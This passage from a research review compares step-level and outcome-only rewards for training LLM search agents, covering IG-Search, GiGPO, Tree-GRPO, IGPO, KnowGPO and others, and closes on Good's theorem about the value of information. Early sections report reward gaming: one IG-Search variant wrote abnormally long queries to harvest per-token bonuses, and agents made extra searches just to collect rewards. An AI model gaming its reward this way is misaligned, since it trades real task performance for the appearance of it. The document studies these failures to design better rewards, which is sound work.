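The clearest measured case of gaming comes from IG-Search. Liang and colleagues trained a version that didn't divide the gain by query length, so each query token received the full bonus. With a gain of 1.72, the bonus is about 0.52 per token, which adds up to 2.6 for a five-token query and 10.3 for a 20-token one. Dividing by length makes the total 0.52 for both queries. Without the division, the model began to write abnormally long queries, and exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.408.

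Penalties for bad searches caused the opposite problem. IG-Search normally multiplies negative gains by 0.1. At full strength, the penalties made the model search less and less, and exact match fell to 0.391, lower than the 0.403 without any step reward. Removing the penalties was also worse than keeping them small. Both failures come from single training runs, and a drop of 0.022 could be partly noise, but Liang and colleagues also observed the changes in behaviour directly.

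PiCA, a method from May 2026, adds a penalty that starts at a set number of searches and rises from there. This discourages agents from running extra searches just to collect the rewards, but it doesn't affect needless searches below the threshold. If the searching agent in the worked example reached its coverage of 0.8 before the penalty began, it would still earn 1.05, compared with 0.90 for the other agent.

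LexiHorizon, from October 2026, gives its bonus only when the answer itself earns reward, whereas Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus went only to wrong answers. LexiHorizon's rule stops an agent from collecting a bonus for good evidence followed by a wrong answer, but it doesn't necessarily stop the agent from searching just for the bonus. Suppose the same rule applied to the coverage bonus in the worked example, and coverage was 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. The searching agent would earn 0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02, still more than the other agent's 0.90. The smallest weight that reverses the order would rise only from 0.0625 to about 0.074. Since wrong answers earn no bonus, five failures in a group would still all get the same reward.

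## A four-method comparison: outcome-only reward holds its own

Most results so far come from researchers comparing their own method with someone else's, often with different training questions, search engines or starting models. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained agents with Search-R1, GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO under nearly the same conditions. Only IGPO rewards a search for what it retrieves, based on how much it raises the probability of the right answer. The other three base all reward on the final answer, although GiGPO and Tree-GRPO divide the credit for it among the steps. They did not test StepSearch, so their results provide little evidence about rewards for finding listed documents.

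All four methods used the same codebase and the same GRPO update, with eight attempts per question. The 9,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the 4,125 test questions came from those three datasets plus PopQA and Bamboogle. Agents had at most four turns with the search tool. For the main comparison, they searched a repaired copy of Wikipedia, because Zhao and colleagues had found that the usual 2018 copy lacks many of the pages needed to answer the questions.

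Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Base, each with two formats for tool calls. In the Hermes format, the model writes each call as structured data (JSON). In the tag format, which Search-R1 introduced, it puts a query between two markers. The base model couldn't write JSON reliably and its Hermes training failed completely, which left five of the six combinations of model and format.

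The methods used different learning rates to prevent collapse, and IGPO scored answers with F1 while Search-R1 used exact match. Every agent's prompt also included an instruction to base its answer strictly on retrieved information, so even the outcome-only agents were instructed to search.

### How Tree-GRPO and GiGPO divide the credit

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, which grows a few initial attempts into trees by branching off new continuations. Each branch reuses the beginning of an existing attempt, so two trees with two extra branches each give six attempts for about as much computation as four.

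Tree-GRPO adds each attempt's advantage within its tree to its advantage across all six attempts. Suppose one tree for the fragrance question branches after the search for Curious. Two of its attempts look up Spears's birthplace and succeed, while the third guesses and fails. All three attempts in the other tree fail.

| Attempt | Within its tree | Across all six | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
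| First tree, right answer (two attempts) | +0.71 | +1.41 | +2.12 |
| First tree, wrong answer | −1.41 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Second tree, wrong answer (three attempts) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

All three attempts in the first tree share the search for Curious, so its within-tree advantages cancel out. Its only remaining credit comes from the wider comparison and averages +0.71.

In Ji and colleagues' own tests on the 2018 Wikipedia, their 7B agent averaged 37.8% exact match on multi-hop questions, compared with 36.4% for ordinary GRPO. The gain was larger at 3B (36.8% against 31.8%). They also report that Tree-GRPO raised the average number of tool calls on multi-hop questions from 2.4 to 3.0, although the method doesn't reward searching.

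GiGPO, introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), relies instead on matching situations across separate attempts. Feng and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks and online shopping, where agents often return to the same room or page. In the household simulation, over 65% of situations recurred. A search agent's situation includes the text it has retrieved, so exact repeats are probably rarer. Zhao and colleagues match situations with similar text rather than requiring them to be identical.

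GiGPO also discounts the final reward once for each step remaining after an action. Suppose two attempts at the fragrance question have both found "McComb, Mississippi". One answers immediately and gets a reward of 1. The other searches again before giving the same answer, so with a discount of 0.95 the extra search is worth 0.95. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so answering immediately gets a step advantage of +1 and the extra search gets −1. Any discount below 1 would give the same result, because GiGPO divides by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would give both attempts an advantage of zero if every attempt in the group had succeeded.

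GiGPO's reward depends only on the answer, but its discount puts a price on searching. Search-R1 and Tree-GRPO have no such price.

### Accuracy in the five settings

The table gives average exact match as a percentage of the test questions.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 44.63 | 49.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 41.81 | 33.77 |
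| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 44.87 | 42.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 41.26 | 38.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 40.53 | 29.70 |

Search-R1 scored highest in three of the five settings but came last in the one with Qwen3-8B and tags. Search-R1 and GiGPO both average about 44.4 across the five settings, compared with 42.6 for Tree-GRPO and 38.7 for IGPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-level credit does not consistently beat outcome-only training. The table supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that outcome-only training is better than GiGPO.

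Some of the rankings depend on details unrelated to the reward. Zhao and colleagues also varied the batch size, the number of questions the model attempts before its next round of updates. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tags, Search-R1 ranked third at the default batch size of 32 but first at 64 and 128. Its score rose by more than 5 points from 32 to 64, reaching 44.93. With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, it ranked first at all five batch sizes from 32 to 512.

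Search-R1 with Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher when it used the Hermes tool-call format, which matches how the model had already learned to call tools. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the same Hermes setting.

IGPO's results varied the most, from 49.12 with Qwen3-8B to 29.70 with the base model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the base model being worse at using what is in its context, which makes changes in the probability it assigns to the right answer a noisy measure of what a search contributed. This is plausible, but IGPO also scored only 33.77 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the Hermes format, and that model is instruction-tuned.

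### How the agents searched

To examine the searches themselves, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B Hermes agents on 2,000 unused questions from the training data. At each search, they gave the untrained Qwen3-8B everything the agent had found so far and asked it to write the next query. They then compared the documents returned by the agent's query and the untrained model's query, using recall for that single search and overlap, which measures how much a search repeated the results of earlier ones.

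| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 63.98% | 63.50% | 59.50% | 66.08% |
| Average searches | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.23% | 49.58% | 39.76% | 43.09% |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.73% | 40.00% | 42.55% | 43.62% |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.20% | 10.48% | 26.51% | 40.15% |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.87% | 7.64% | 8.66% | 36.02% |

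Search-R1's queries found less of the needed evidence than the untrained model's did from the same starting point, but they also returned fewer repeated results. Training on final answers improved something other than recall per search, perhaps how the agent used what it found.

Only GiGPO improved recall, by almost 10 points. Some of that gain could come from sending more queries or requesting more documents in each call, since the Hermes search tool lets the model do both. Zhao and colleagues report the number of search turns but not the number of queries per call, which would settle this.

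When the untrained model took over from the same point, its overlap was nearly as high as IGPO's 40.15%. Most of IGPO's repetition therefore seems to come from making a third search when there was little left to find, rather than from how its agent wrote queries. Tree-GRPO's agent, however, repeated far more than the untrained model did, so the way it wrote its queries must be partly responsible.

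IGPO's extra searches may still have been useful, since it was the most accurate of the four on these questions. But it doesn't seem to have adjusted how many searches it made to suit the question. No agent with the four-turn limit averaged more than 3.00 searches, which suggests that the limit allowed three searches and an answer. IGPO averaged 2.99 over the main test questions, so it must have made three searches on nearly all of them, even though almost a quarter came from PopQA, whose questions mostly ask for a single fact. When Zhao and colleagues raised its limit to 32 turns without retraining it, it still averaged 3.00.

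### Do the rewards explain the searching?

Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's small number of searches to its discount, and the rest of their results fit this explanation well. GiGPO averaged between 1.58 and 1.67 searches in each of the five settings, fewer than Search-R1 every time. It also searched less than Search-R1 at every batch size they tried with either model.

They say that IGPO over-searches because its information-gain rewards dominate the update when the answer is wrong. This explanation is less convincing because IGPO subtracts the group's average search reward, so an additional search can reduce the reward as well as increase it. Consistent with this, the number of searches varied.

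| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | Tree-GRPO | IGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 1.72 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 2.09 | 1.58 | 2.01 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 2.13 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 2.11 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.74 | 1.00 |

IGPO searched more than Search-R1 only in the two Hermes settings, and with Qwen3-8B that result depended on the batch size. At batch sizes of 64 and above, IGPO averaged about 1.5 searches, fewer than Search-R1 at each size.

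With the base model, IGPO ended up making one search per question. This worked on PopQA, where it scored 43.27, the highest of the four methods. On the multi-hop MuSiQue, it scored 6.90, while Search-R1 scored 25.20. Noisy rewards might explain the low accuracy, but they don't obviously explain why the agent settled on exactly one search. Perhaps the first search usually raised the probability of the answer the most, so later searches fell below the group's average and lost reward.

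A reward for information gain thus produced one agent that always searched once and another that nearly always searched three times. It is hard to tell from either number how much the agent's searching depended on what it still needed to know.

Tree-GRPO searched more than Search-R1 in only one of the five settings, so the increase in searching that Ji and colleagues saw doesn't seem to be general. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GiGPO's discount penalises extra turns and IGPO rewards each search, while Tree-GRPO's comparisons between branches do neither.

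### More room to search

Zhao and colleagues retrained the Qwen3-8B Hermes agents with limits of 8, 16 and 32 turns. They write that under the 32-turn limit, Search-R1 and IGPO averaged about eight searches and the other two methods about four, but the figures in their detailed results are much lower.

| Method | Searches, limit of 4 | Exact match, limit of 4 | Searches, limit of 32 | Exact match, limit of 32 |
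| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 1.72 | 49.49 | 5.40 | 43.25 |
| GiGPO | 1.62 | 47.23 | 1.41 | 42.29 |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.07 | 44.63 | 2.54 | 44.29 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 49.12 | 2.16 | 44.89 |

On these figures, only Search-R1 searched much more, and it became less accurate. Outcome-only reward doesn't penalize searches, so an agent can learn to make many that don't help, as long as they rarely lead it to a wrong answer. But Search-R1's lowest score, 37.87, came with a limit of 16, when it made just 2.51 searches. Zhao and colleagues interpret the falling scores as persistent instability when attempts can be long.

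The extra searching also made the agent dependent on a high turn limit. The Search-R1 agent trained with 32 turns fell from 43.25 to 22.12 when tested with a limit of four. The prompt doesn't state the limit, so many of its attempts may have run out of turns before it answered. The agent trained with four turns scored the same when given 32, and made 1.73 searches on average.

Zhao and colleagues think that these question sets are too easy to show the value of deeper searching, since eight searches are nearly always enough to answer them. We therefore can't infer much from the results about how outcome-only reward would affect searching on tasks that need dozens of steps.

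### Right answers without the evidence

The 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in most of these experiments is missing 295,331 of the supporting documents listed for HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. So for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the agent could not retrieve all of the listed evidence, however well it searched.

Those questions produce no update when an agent gets all eight attempts wrong or all eight right, because the rewards are equal. Search-R1's agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once during training, including 831 that it got right on all eight attempts. The other 866 had both right and wrong answers, so almost a tenth of the training questions produced updates that may have had little to do with finding evidence. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such questions.

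Suppose the page with Spears's birthplace were missing. Eight attempts search for it, get irrelevant passages, and answer from memory, and three of them are correct. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each incorrect one gets −0.77. If every attempt made the same useless search, the updates for and against it would cancel out. But if two of the correct attempts and none of the incorrect ones had reworded the query and searched again, that second search would get +1.29 both times with nothing to offset it, even though it also found nothing. Training would then reinforce searching again after a failed query because two guesses happened to be right.

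Such luck mostly adds noise, but irrelevant passages could also have a consistent effect if they make the model less likely to rely on a correct memory. Attempts with fewer searches would then succeed more often, much as in the experiment with random passages. The agents trained on the incomplete Wikipedia did search less with GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO, but they searched more with Search-R1 (2.23 searches instead of 1.72 when tested on the repaired copy).

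Zhao and colleagues can't be sure that all of these successes came from memory, because another page might state the same fact as a missing one, or an agent could find part of the evidence and guess the rest. Still, outcome-only reward is the same whether the agent found the answer or already knew it. *Search-G1* (2026) proposes a reward meant to separate these cases by favouring searches whose evidence affects the answer, and direct answers when the model doesn't need to search. The problem extends beyond missing pages. In *Chaining the Evidence*, a web agent trained on outcomes alone tended to find an answer from the last few links of a question without checking the other conditions, and it cited fewer pages than an agent trained only by imitation.

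Zhao and colleagues repaired the corpus by adding the missing documents, then retrained all four agents. The table shows average exact match with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Original corpus for training and testing | Original for training, repaired for testing | Repaired for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 36.15 | 43.69 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 36.86 | 44.11 | 47.23 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.76 | 42.57 | 44.63 |
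| IGPO | 36.44 | 43.70 | 49.12 |

Using the repaired corpus for both training and testing raised scores by 9 to 13 points, whereas the largest difference between methods in any column is 4.86. Much of the improvement comes from having the evidence available during testing. Repairing the corpus for training alone added between 2.06 and 5.80 points. Search-R1 and IGPO gained more from this than the largest difference between methods, but GiGPO and Tree-GRPO did not.

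The methods scored nearly the same with the original corpus. Search-R1 ranked third with that corpus and first with the repaired one. A small lead on the 2018 Wikipedia, such as Tree-GRPO's 1.4 points at 7B in Ji and colleagues' tests, is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

Zhao and colleagues also dropped the 3,321 questions with missing evidence and trained on the rest. The choice of training corpus then made little difference, with gaps of 0.22 to 1.03 points. All four methods also scored roughly 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than when trained on all 9,000 questions with the original corpus, despite having a third fewer questions. (Two of the published tables disagree about which score belongs to which corpus, but there is a gain either way.) This is good evidence that the dropped questions harmed training.

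IGPO scored highest in both these comparisons, beating Search-R1 by 46.84 to 45.81 in the first and 47.87 to 46.09 in the second. A reward for information gain may be more useful when the corpus contains the information the agent needs. Huang and colleagues built their training questions from passages known to be in the corpus, and in their experiments step-level credit beat outcome-only reward.

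## Coverage rewards placed on the query: step-level reward helps

Jin and colleagues gave a retrieval bonus to the whole attempt, based only on whether a passage contained the final answer. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues varied only the retrieval reward and which tokens received credit for it, changing each separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 14,000 questions with the same training budget each time.

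### Questions with known evidence

The training questions are built from pairs of entities that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and have a relation in the Wikidata database, such as a person and a university they attended. Huang and colleagues made some questions by linking these relations into chains, and others by combining them into conditions that only one answer meets. A language model described each starting entity without naming it, and templates supplied the rest of the question. Each question takes one to four steps, and each step has its own answer and supporting passages. All of those passages are in the collection the agent searches.

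The agent gets four turns, enough for about three searches and an answer, and each search returns three passages. The outcome reward is the answer's F1 score, and GRPO compares five attempts per question.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it takes three steps: identify the monarch (Naratheinkha), find his father (Narathu), and find the father's dynasty (Pagan). In one attempt, the first search returned a passage that identifies Naratheinkha and another that gives Narathu's dynasty, but none showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. The three retrieval signals give this search different scores.

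| Signal | What it measures | Score after the first search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of steps whose passages the agent has retrieved | 2/3 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | The same, but a step counts only once the steps it depends on count | 1/3 |
| Answer match | Whether any retrieved passage contains the final answer | 1 |

If the next search found the missing link, coverage would rise by 1/3. Coverage with prerequisites would rise by 2/3, because finding the link also lets the dynasty step count. Both would end at 1, so they differ only in which search gets the credit. Under all three signals, finding the same evidence again earns no reward.

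Answer match is much easier to satisfy than coverage. In a sample of attempts from early training runs, answer match averaged 0.54, while coverage with prerequisites averaged 0.21.

### Crediting the attempt or the query

Huang and colleagues tried each signal in two ways. The first adds 0.25 times the attempt's total retrieval score to the answer's F1. The second leaves the answer's advantage unchanged and gives separate credit to the words of each query, based on how much the search found compared with searches at the same position in the other attempts.

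Suppose all five attempts at the Burma question fail. One attempt's first search covers one of the three steps, and no other search finds anything. The first-search gains are then 1/3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which normalise to +1.79 for the useful search and −0.45 for the others. If the reward goes to the whole attempt, every token in the attempt with the useful search gets +1.79, including its wrong answer. If the credit goes to the query, only the query's words get it. (Its exact size also depends on a coefficient of 0.5 and on the length of the tool call. A 20-token call with a 10-token query would get +1.79 per query token.)

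The second method should have little direct effect on how often the agent searches. It compares searches only with other searches, so the credits at each position roughly cancel. The credits also don't apply to the tokens that open a tool call. In the fragrance example, every attempt that searched began by looking up Curious. If those searches returned the same passages, none would get extra credit, even though the search was necessary. Adding coverage to the reward for the whole attempt, by contrast, raises the reward for an extra search that finds something.

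### Accuracy

Outcome-only training gave an average F1 of 51.25% over 3,197 questions from the seven usual question sets. The table shows the scores for the other twelve agents.

| Placement of the reward | Coverage | Coverage with prerequisites | Answer match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole attempt | 52.64 | 52.82 | 52.66 |
| Query | 54.34 | 52.96 | 53.51 |
| Query, credits shuffled | 52.22 | – | 50.39 |
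| Query, only in tied groups | 52.07 | – | 51.32 |
| Query, only in groups without a tie | 54.02 | – | 52.07 |

Each figure comes from the final version of one trained agent. Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so we can only judge the noise roughly, by comparing the two coverage signals. The signals differed at some point in only 310 of 7,680 sampled attempts (4%), yet the agents trained with them on the query scored 54.34 and 52.96. That 1.4-point gap could easily be mostly noise, though Huang and colleagues may be right to conclude that waiting for prerequisites makes query credit less useful.

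The gain of 3.09 from placing the coverage reward on the query is more than twice that gap. It appears on all seven question sets, and exact match rose by a similar amount, from 39.22% to 42.63%. Most of the improvement is on multi-hop questions, where F1 rose by 4.81, compared with 1.23 on the other questions.

There is weaker evidence that credit works better on the query than on the whole attempt. Average F1 across the three signals was 53.60 with credit on the query and 52.71 with credit on the attempt. For coverage with prerequisites, exact match was slightly lower with credit on the query than on the attempt.

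All of these gains are measured against the same outcome-only run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all be inflated. Results on the seven question sets also influenced decisions during development, which could favour the new methods.

### Giving the credit to the wrong search

Several kinds of extra reward helped StepSearch's 3B model, so perhaps any extra reward on the queries would have helped here too. To test this, Huang and colleagues calculated the credits as before but shuffled them among attempts at the same question. A query that found nothing could then receive credit for what a query in another attempt had found.

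Shuffling the credit lowered F1 by 2.12 for coverage and 3.12 for answer match. For coverage, F1 fell by 3.73 on multi-hop questions and only 0.39 on the others. With shuffled answer-match credit, the agent did slightly worse than with no retrieval reward. This is good evidence that giving credit to the right search matters, especially since F1 fell for both signals.

The shuffled coverage agent still scored 0.97 above outcome-only training. This gap could be noise, or it could reflect some correct credit, because a random shuffle leaves one item in its original place on average.

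### Breaking ties explains little of the gain

A main reason for adding step-level rewards was to break ties in groups with tied answer scores. But when Huang and colleagues gave coverage credit only to those groups, most of the gain disappeared. When they gave credit to every group except those, F1 fell by only 0.32.

Attempts that tie on the answer often tie on retrieval as well. Of 768 groups from early training runs, 332 had tied answer scores, and total coverage with prerequisites differed in only 63 of those. Restricting the credit to tied groups therefore probably removed most of it. (Attempts with equal totals can still get different query credit if they found the evidence at different searches.)

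In groups without a tie, credit on the query can offset the negative advantage that a good query gets when the answer is wrong.

In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) multiply their step-level credit by the size of the outcome advantage, so the credit is zero in every tied group. Their 8B web-search agent still beat ordinary GRPO on all four tests, by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

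### More evidence from almost the same number of searches

To see how the searching itself had changed, Huang and colleagues gave 1,200 more constructed questions to the outcome-only agent and the agent that received coverage credit for its queries.

| | Outcome only | Coverage on the query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean coverage | 27.51% | 31.97% |
| Questions with no listed evidence found | 616 | 551 |
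| Questions with all listed evidence found | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Coverage rose by 16% in relative terms, while the number of searches rose by 4%. If the extra searches had found evidence at the outcome-only agent's average rate, they would have raised coverage to only 28.6%, which accounts for about a quarter of the actual gain. The rest apparently came from better queries. At the same level of coverage, the two agents' answers were about equally good, so the new agent seems to have improved more at finding evidence than at using it.

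The four-turn limit left little room for the search count to rise, however, and the difference might have been bigger with a looser limit. Some of the coverage gain may also come from familiar material, since 507 of the 1,200 questions share evidence with the training questions.

Anyone who used search counts to measure a drive to gather information would rate the two agents almost the same, although training rewarded one for finding evidence and the other only for its answers. The number of searches can change only slightly while what they find changes much more.

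In one example, the agents had to find where an American historian of visual media has been a professor since 1966. The outcome-only agent took three searches to find Robert Rosenstone and his institution, Caltech. The coverage agent found both with its first search. Its second query already named Caltech and retrieved the second listed passage. Both agents answered correctly.

The coverage agent searched less in this case, but it didn't need its second search to answer the question, and its training had rewarded searches of that kind. It might have been checking the answer or might have learned to keep collecting passages. Huang and colleagues picked this example from three that met their criteria, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

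### KnowGPO: rewarding new facts on the open web

In *KnowGPO*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also rewarded each step for new knowledge, but on longer tasks with live web search. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 8,100 search trajectories. They then ran reinforcement learning on only 649 questions, which the model answered correctly about half the time.

They break each question into the individual facts needed to answer it. One question, about a Chinese forester's birth year, requires twelve facts, including who his mentor was and which plant he studied. After each search, another language model checks which facts the agent's findings support, and the reward is the number of newly supported facts. The checker's judgements matched those of human annotators 94.7% of the time. Unless a fact is common knowledge, it counts only if the agent found it by searching, so an agent can earn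 the reward by looking up a fact it could have recalled.

KnowGPO compares steps that start from the same set of established facts. Suppose four searches start from the same position and find 2, 1, 1 and 0 new facts. Their step advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The final advantage is 70% outcome and 30% step. If the best of these searches belongs to a failed attempt with an outcome advantage of −0.82, it gets

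0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 1.41 = −0.15

Training still discourages this search, but much less than it would with outcome-only reward.

The outcome part of the reward is there to stop the agent from gathering information for its own sake. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiments don't show that the agent would do so without it, because Chen and colleagues never trained on the step reward alone. They tried step weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Average accuracy over the four tests was 37.0% for ordinary GRPO, 40.8% with a step weight of 0.3 and 39.1% with 0.5.

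With a weight of 0, the formula reduces to ordinary GRPO, so the weight-0 agent and the GRPO agent should have scored about the same. On one test, Xbench-2510, the weight-0 agent scored 28.0% and the GRPO agent 34.0%. The difference is probably noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that grouping by knowledge affects learning even at a weight of 0, but under their formula the groups have no effect on the update at that weight.

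KnowGPO's gains of 2 points on each of the two Xbench tests are therefore weak evidence. Its gains on BrowseComp-ZH (5.9 points) and GAIA (5.2) are more convincing, because the two supposedly identical agents differed by only about 1 point there. But Chen and colleagues compared the weights on the same tests they used for their main results.

The KnowGPO agent also searched slightly less than the GRPO agent, averaging 9.6 search turns to GRPO's 10.2 when the published averages are weighted by the number of questions. In one example from the paper, both agents found the right answer, "fluffy", by the eighth step. The GRPO agent kept searching, found other descriptions of the same idea, and changed its answer to "softened".

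The average turn counts give little support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that KnowGPO learned to adapt its searching to the question. Both agents searched least on questions that both got right, and each agent's highest average for a group of questions was 4.5 turns above its lowest.

KnowGPO's step advantages, like the query credit in Huang and colleagues' experiments, compare searches with other searches and leave out the final answer. They favour better searches over worse ones but don't give searching itself a positive average reward. This may help explain why neither method increased the number of searches much.

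### Why earlier retrieval rewards did less

The table compares the main positive and null results. For Zhao and colleagues, it shows IGPO's results relative to Search-R1's.

| Study | What earned the reward | Where the credit went | Models | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Retrieving the answer, if the final answer was wrong | Whole attempt | Qwen2.5 base, 3B and 7B | −4.9 to +0.3 |
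| Zhao and colleagues | A rise in the right answer's probability | Individual turns | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −15.8 to +0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Coverage of listed evidence | Query | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +3.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | New facts established | Individual steps | Qwen3-8B | +3.8 |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different rewards. In the newer experiments, the reward most similar to Jin and colleagues' bonus is answer match added to the whole attempt. It raised exact match by 2.1 points, while Jin and colleagues' bonus changed it by +0.3 and −1.0 points in their GRPO runs. Both sets of results are compatible with a small effect plus noise.

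Huang and colleagues add the retrieval reward whether or not the answer is right, so a fully right answer still scores one point more than a completely wrong one with the same evidence. Jin and colleagues give their bonus only to wrong answers, which narrows that gap.

KnowGPO's advantage probably comes more from what its reward measures than from where it assigns credit. IGPO already credited individual turns, and it did not consistently beat outcome-only reward. Chen and colleagues trained IGPO and GiGPO from the same starting model and on the same questions as KnowGPO, which makes differences in data or model a less likely explanation. IGPO and GiGPO averaged 37.5% and 37.8%, close to GRPO's 37.0% and consistent with Zhao and colleagues' null result, while KnowGPO reached 40.8%. KnowGPO's grouping also contributed, since rewarding new facts without it gave 38.4%.

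A step-level reward can also fail because the system that calculates it is unreliable. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has an evaluator model answer the question after each search and rewards the search for any improvement in the answer's F1. The researchers tried five evaluators not trained for this job, including GPT-4o and the search agent itself. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the resulting agent did worse than one trained with no step-level reward.

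When the agent was trained to evaluate as well as search, the method raised F1 from 58.4 to 60.6 on HotpotQA and from 28.8 to 30.7 on MuSiQue. Much of this gain came from the step reward, because an agent with the same evaluation training but no step reward scored only 58.8 and 27.6.

Retrieval may be the wrong thing to reward when the main difficulty is using the evidence. Liu and colleagues built a map of the entities connected to each answer and rewarded their web agent for reaching entities closer to it. In their example, the question asks where the director of *Inception* was born, so finding Christopher Nolan earns more than finding that the film is science fiction. With rewards for retrieval alone, the 8B agent scored below GRPO on three of four tests. It beat GRPO on all four only when it was also rewarded for mentioning the entities in its later reasoning. Errors in the map could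 also remove the benefit. When they deleted 10% of the map's entities, the agent's score on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 22.2% to 19.4%, just below GRPO's 19.7%.

Step-level rewards may help more when outcome-only reward teaches shortcuts. In *Chaining the Evidence*, tool calls fell early in training both with and without rewards for evidence, as the agents learned to avoid running out of space. With outcome-only reward, tool calls then rose slightly before falling continuously. The developers attribute this to the agent settling on shortcuts that the outcome reward couldn't penalise.

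The training data probably matters too, but having all the evidence available isn't enough. IGPO with Qwen3-8B still scored slightly lower than Search-R1 on Zhao and colleagues' repaired Wikipedia.

The role of the model is harder to judge. IGPO did worst with a base model, but StepSearch's reward for new evidence gave its largest gains to a 3B base model, so a weak starting model doesn't rule out a benefit from step-level rewards. Training Jin and colleagues' base models on their original questions, with coverage credit on the queries, would show whether their bonus failed because of its design or because of the models and data.

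## Is unrewarded searching better evidence of an instrumental tendency?

Search-R1's agent and StepSearch's agent both search before they answer, but only StepSearch's earned reward for the searches themselves. A model has an instrumental tendency to search if it searches because searching helps it answer. Whether Search-R1's searching is better evidence of this tendency depends mostly on how often a model without the tendency would search anyway. The reasons for expecting the tendency also matter.

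### Why information should help with most goals

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for an ideal reasoner. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024) reconstructs the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

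Someone who decides without looking has to pick one act to cover every possible finding. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each finding, and can always ignore the finding and do what they would have done anyway. In symbols, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of finding *k* times the expected value of act *j* given that finding. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

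The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding now.

Suppose an agent thinks the answer to a question is McComb with probability 0.6 and Kentwood with probability 0.4, and a right answer is worth 1. Searching carries no penalty and returns a passage that names the right town 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%.

| | Passage names McComb | Passage names Kentwood | Total |
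| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer McComb | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Always answer Kentwood | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Best answer for each passage | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Searching raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.80. If the agent had started 90% sure of McComb, it would answer McComb whichever town the passage named, and searching would not raise its expected score. Information has positive value only if some finding would change what the agent does.

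The proof works for any set of values, which is why information-gathering is a natural candidate for convergent behaviour. But Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking must use up no money, time or opportunities, and must not affect the events that determine whether the acts succeed. The agent must also maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by the standard rules of probability.

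Search agents don't meet these conditions. They are allowed only a few actions, and each search uses one. A 7-billion-parameter model is also not an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner would ignore random passages, but such passages probably made Jin and colleagues' agent give worse answers.

The theorem can fail even for very careful reasoners. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning who the villain is would be free, but it would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" seems twice as likely as "odd" and the observer buys the losing bet. The same thing happens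 at every position, so it's better not to look.

The clock case depends on the contentious assumption that the observer can't tell exactly what the glance revealed. If they could, they could work out that the hand must be at the middle position. Bradley and Steele also show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs. Even so, we should expect looking up a birthplace to help with a question about birthplaces.

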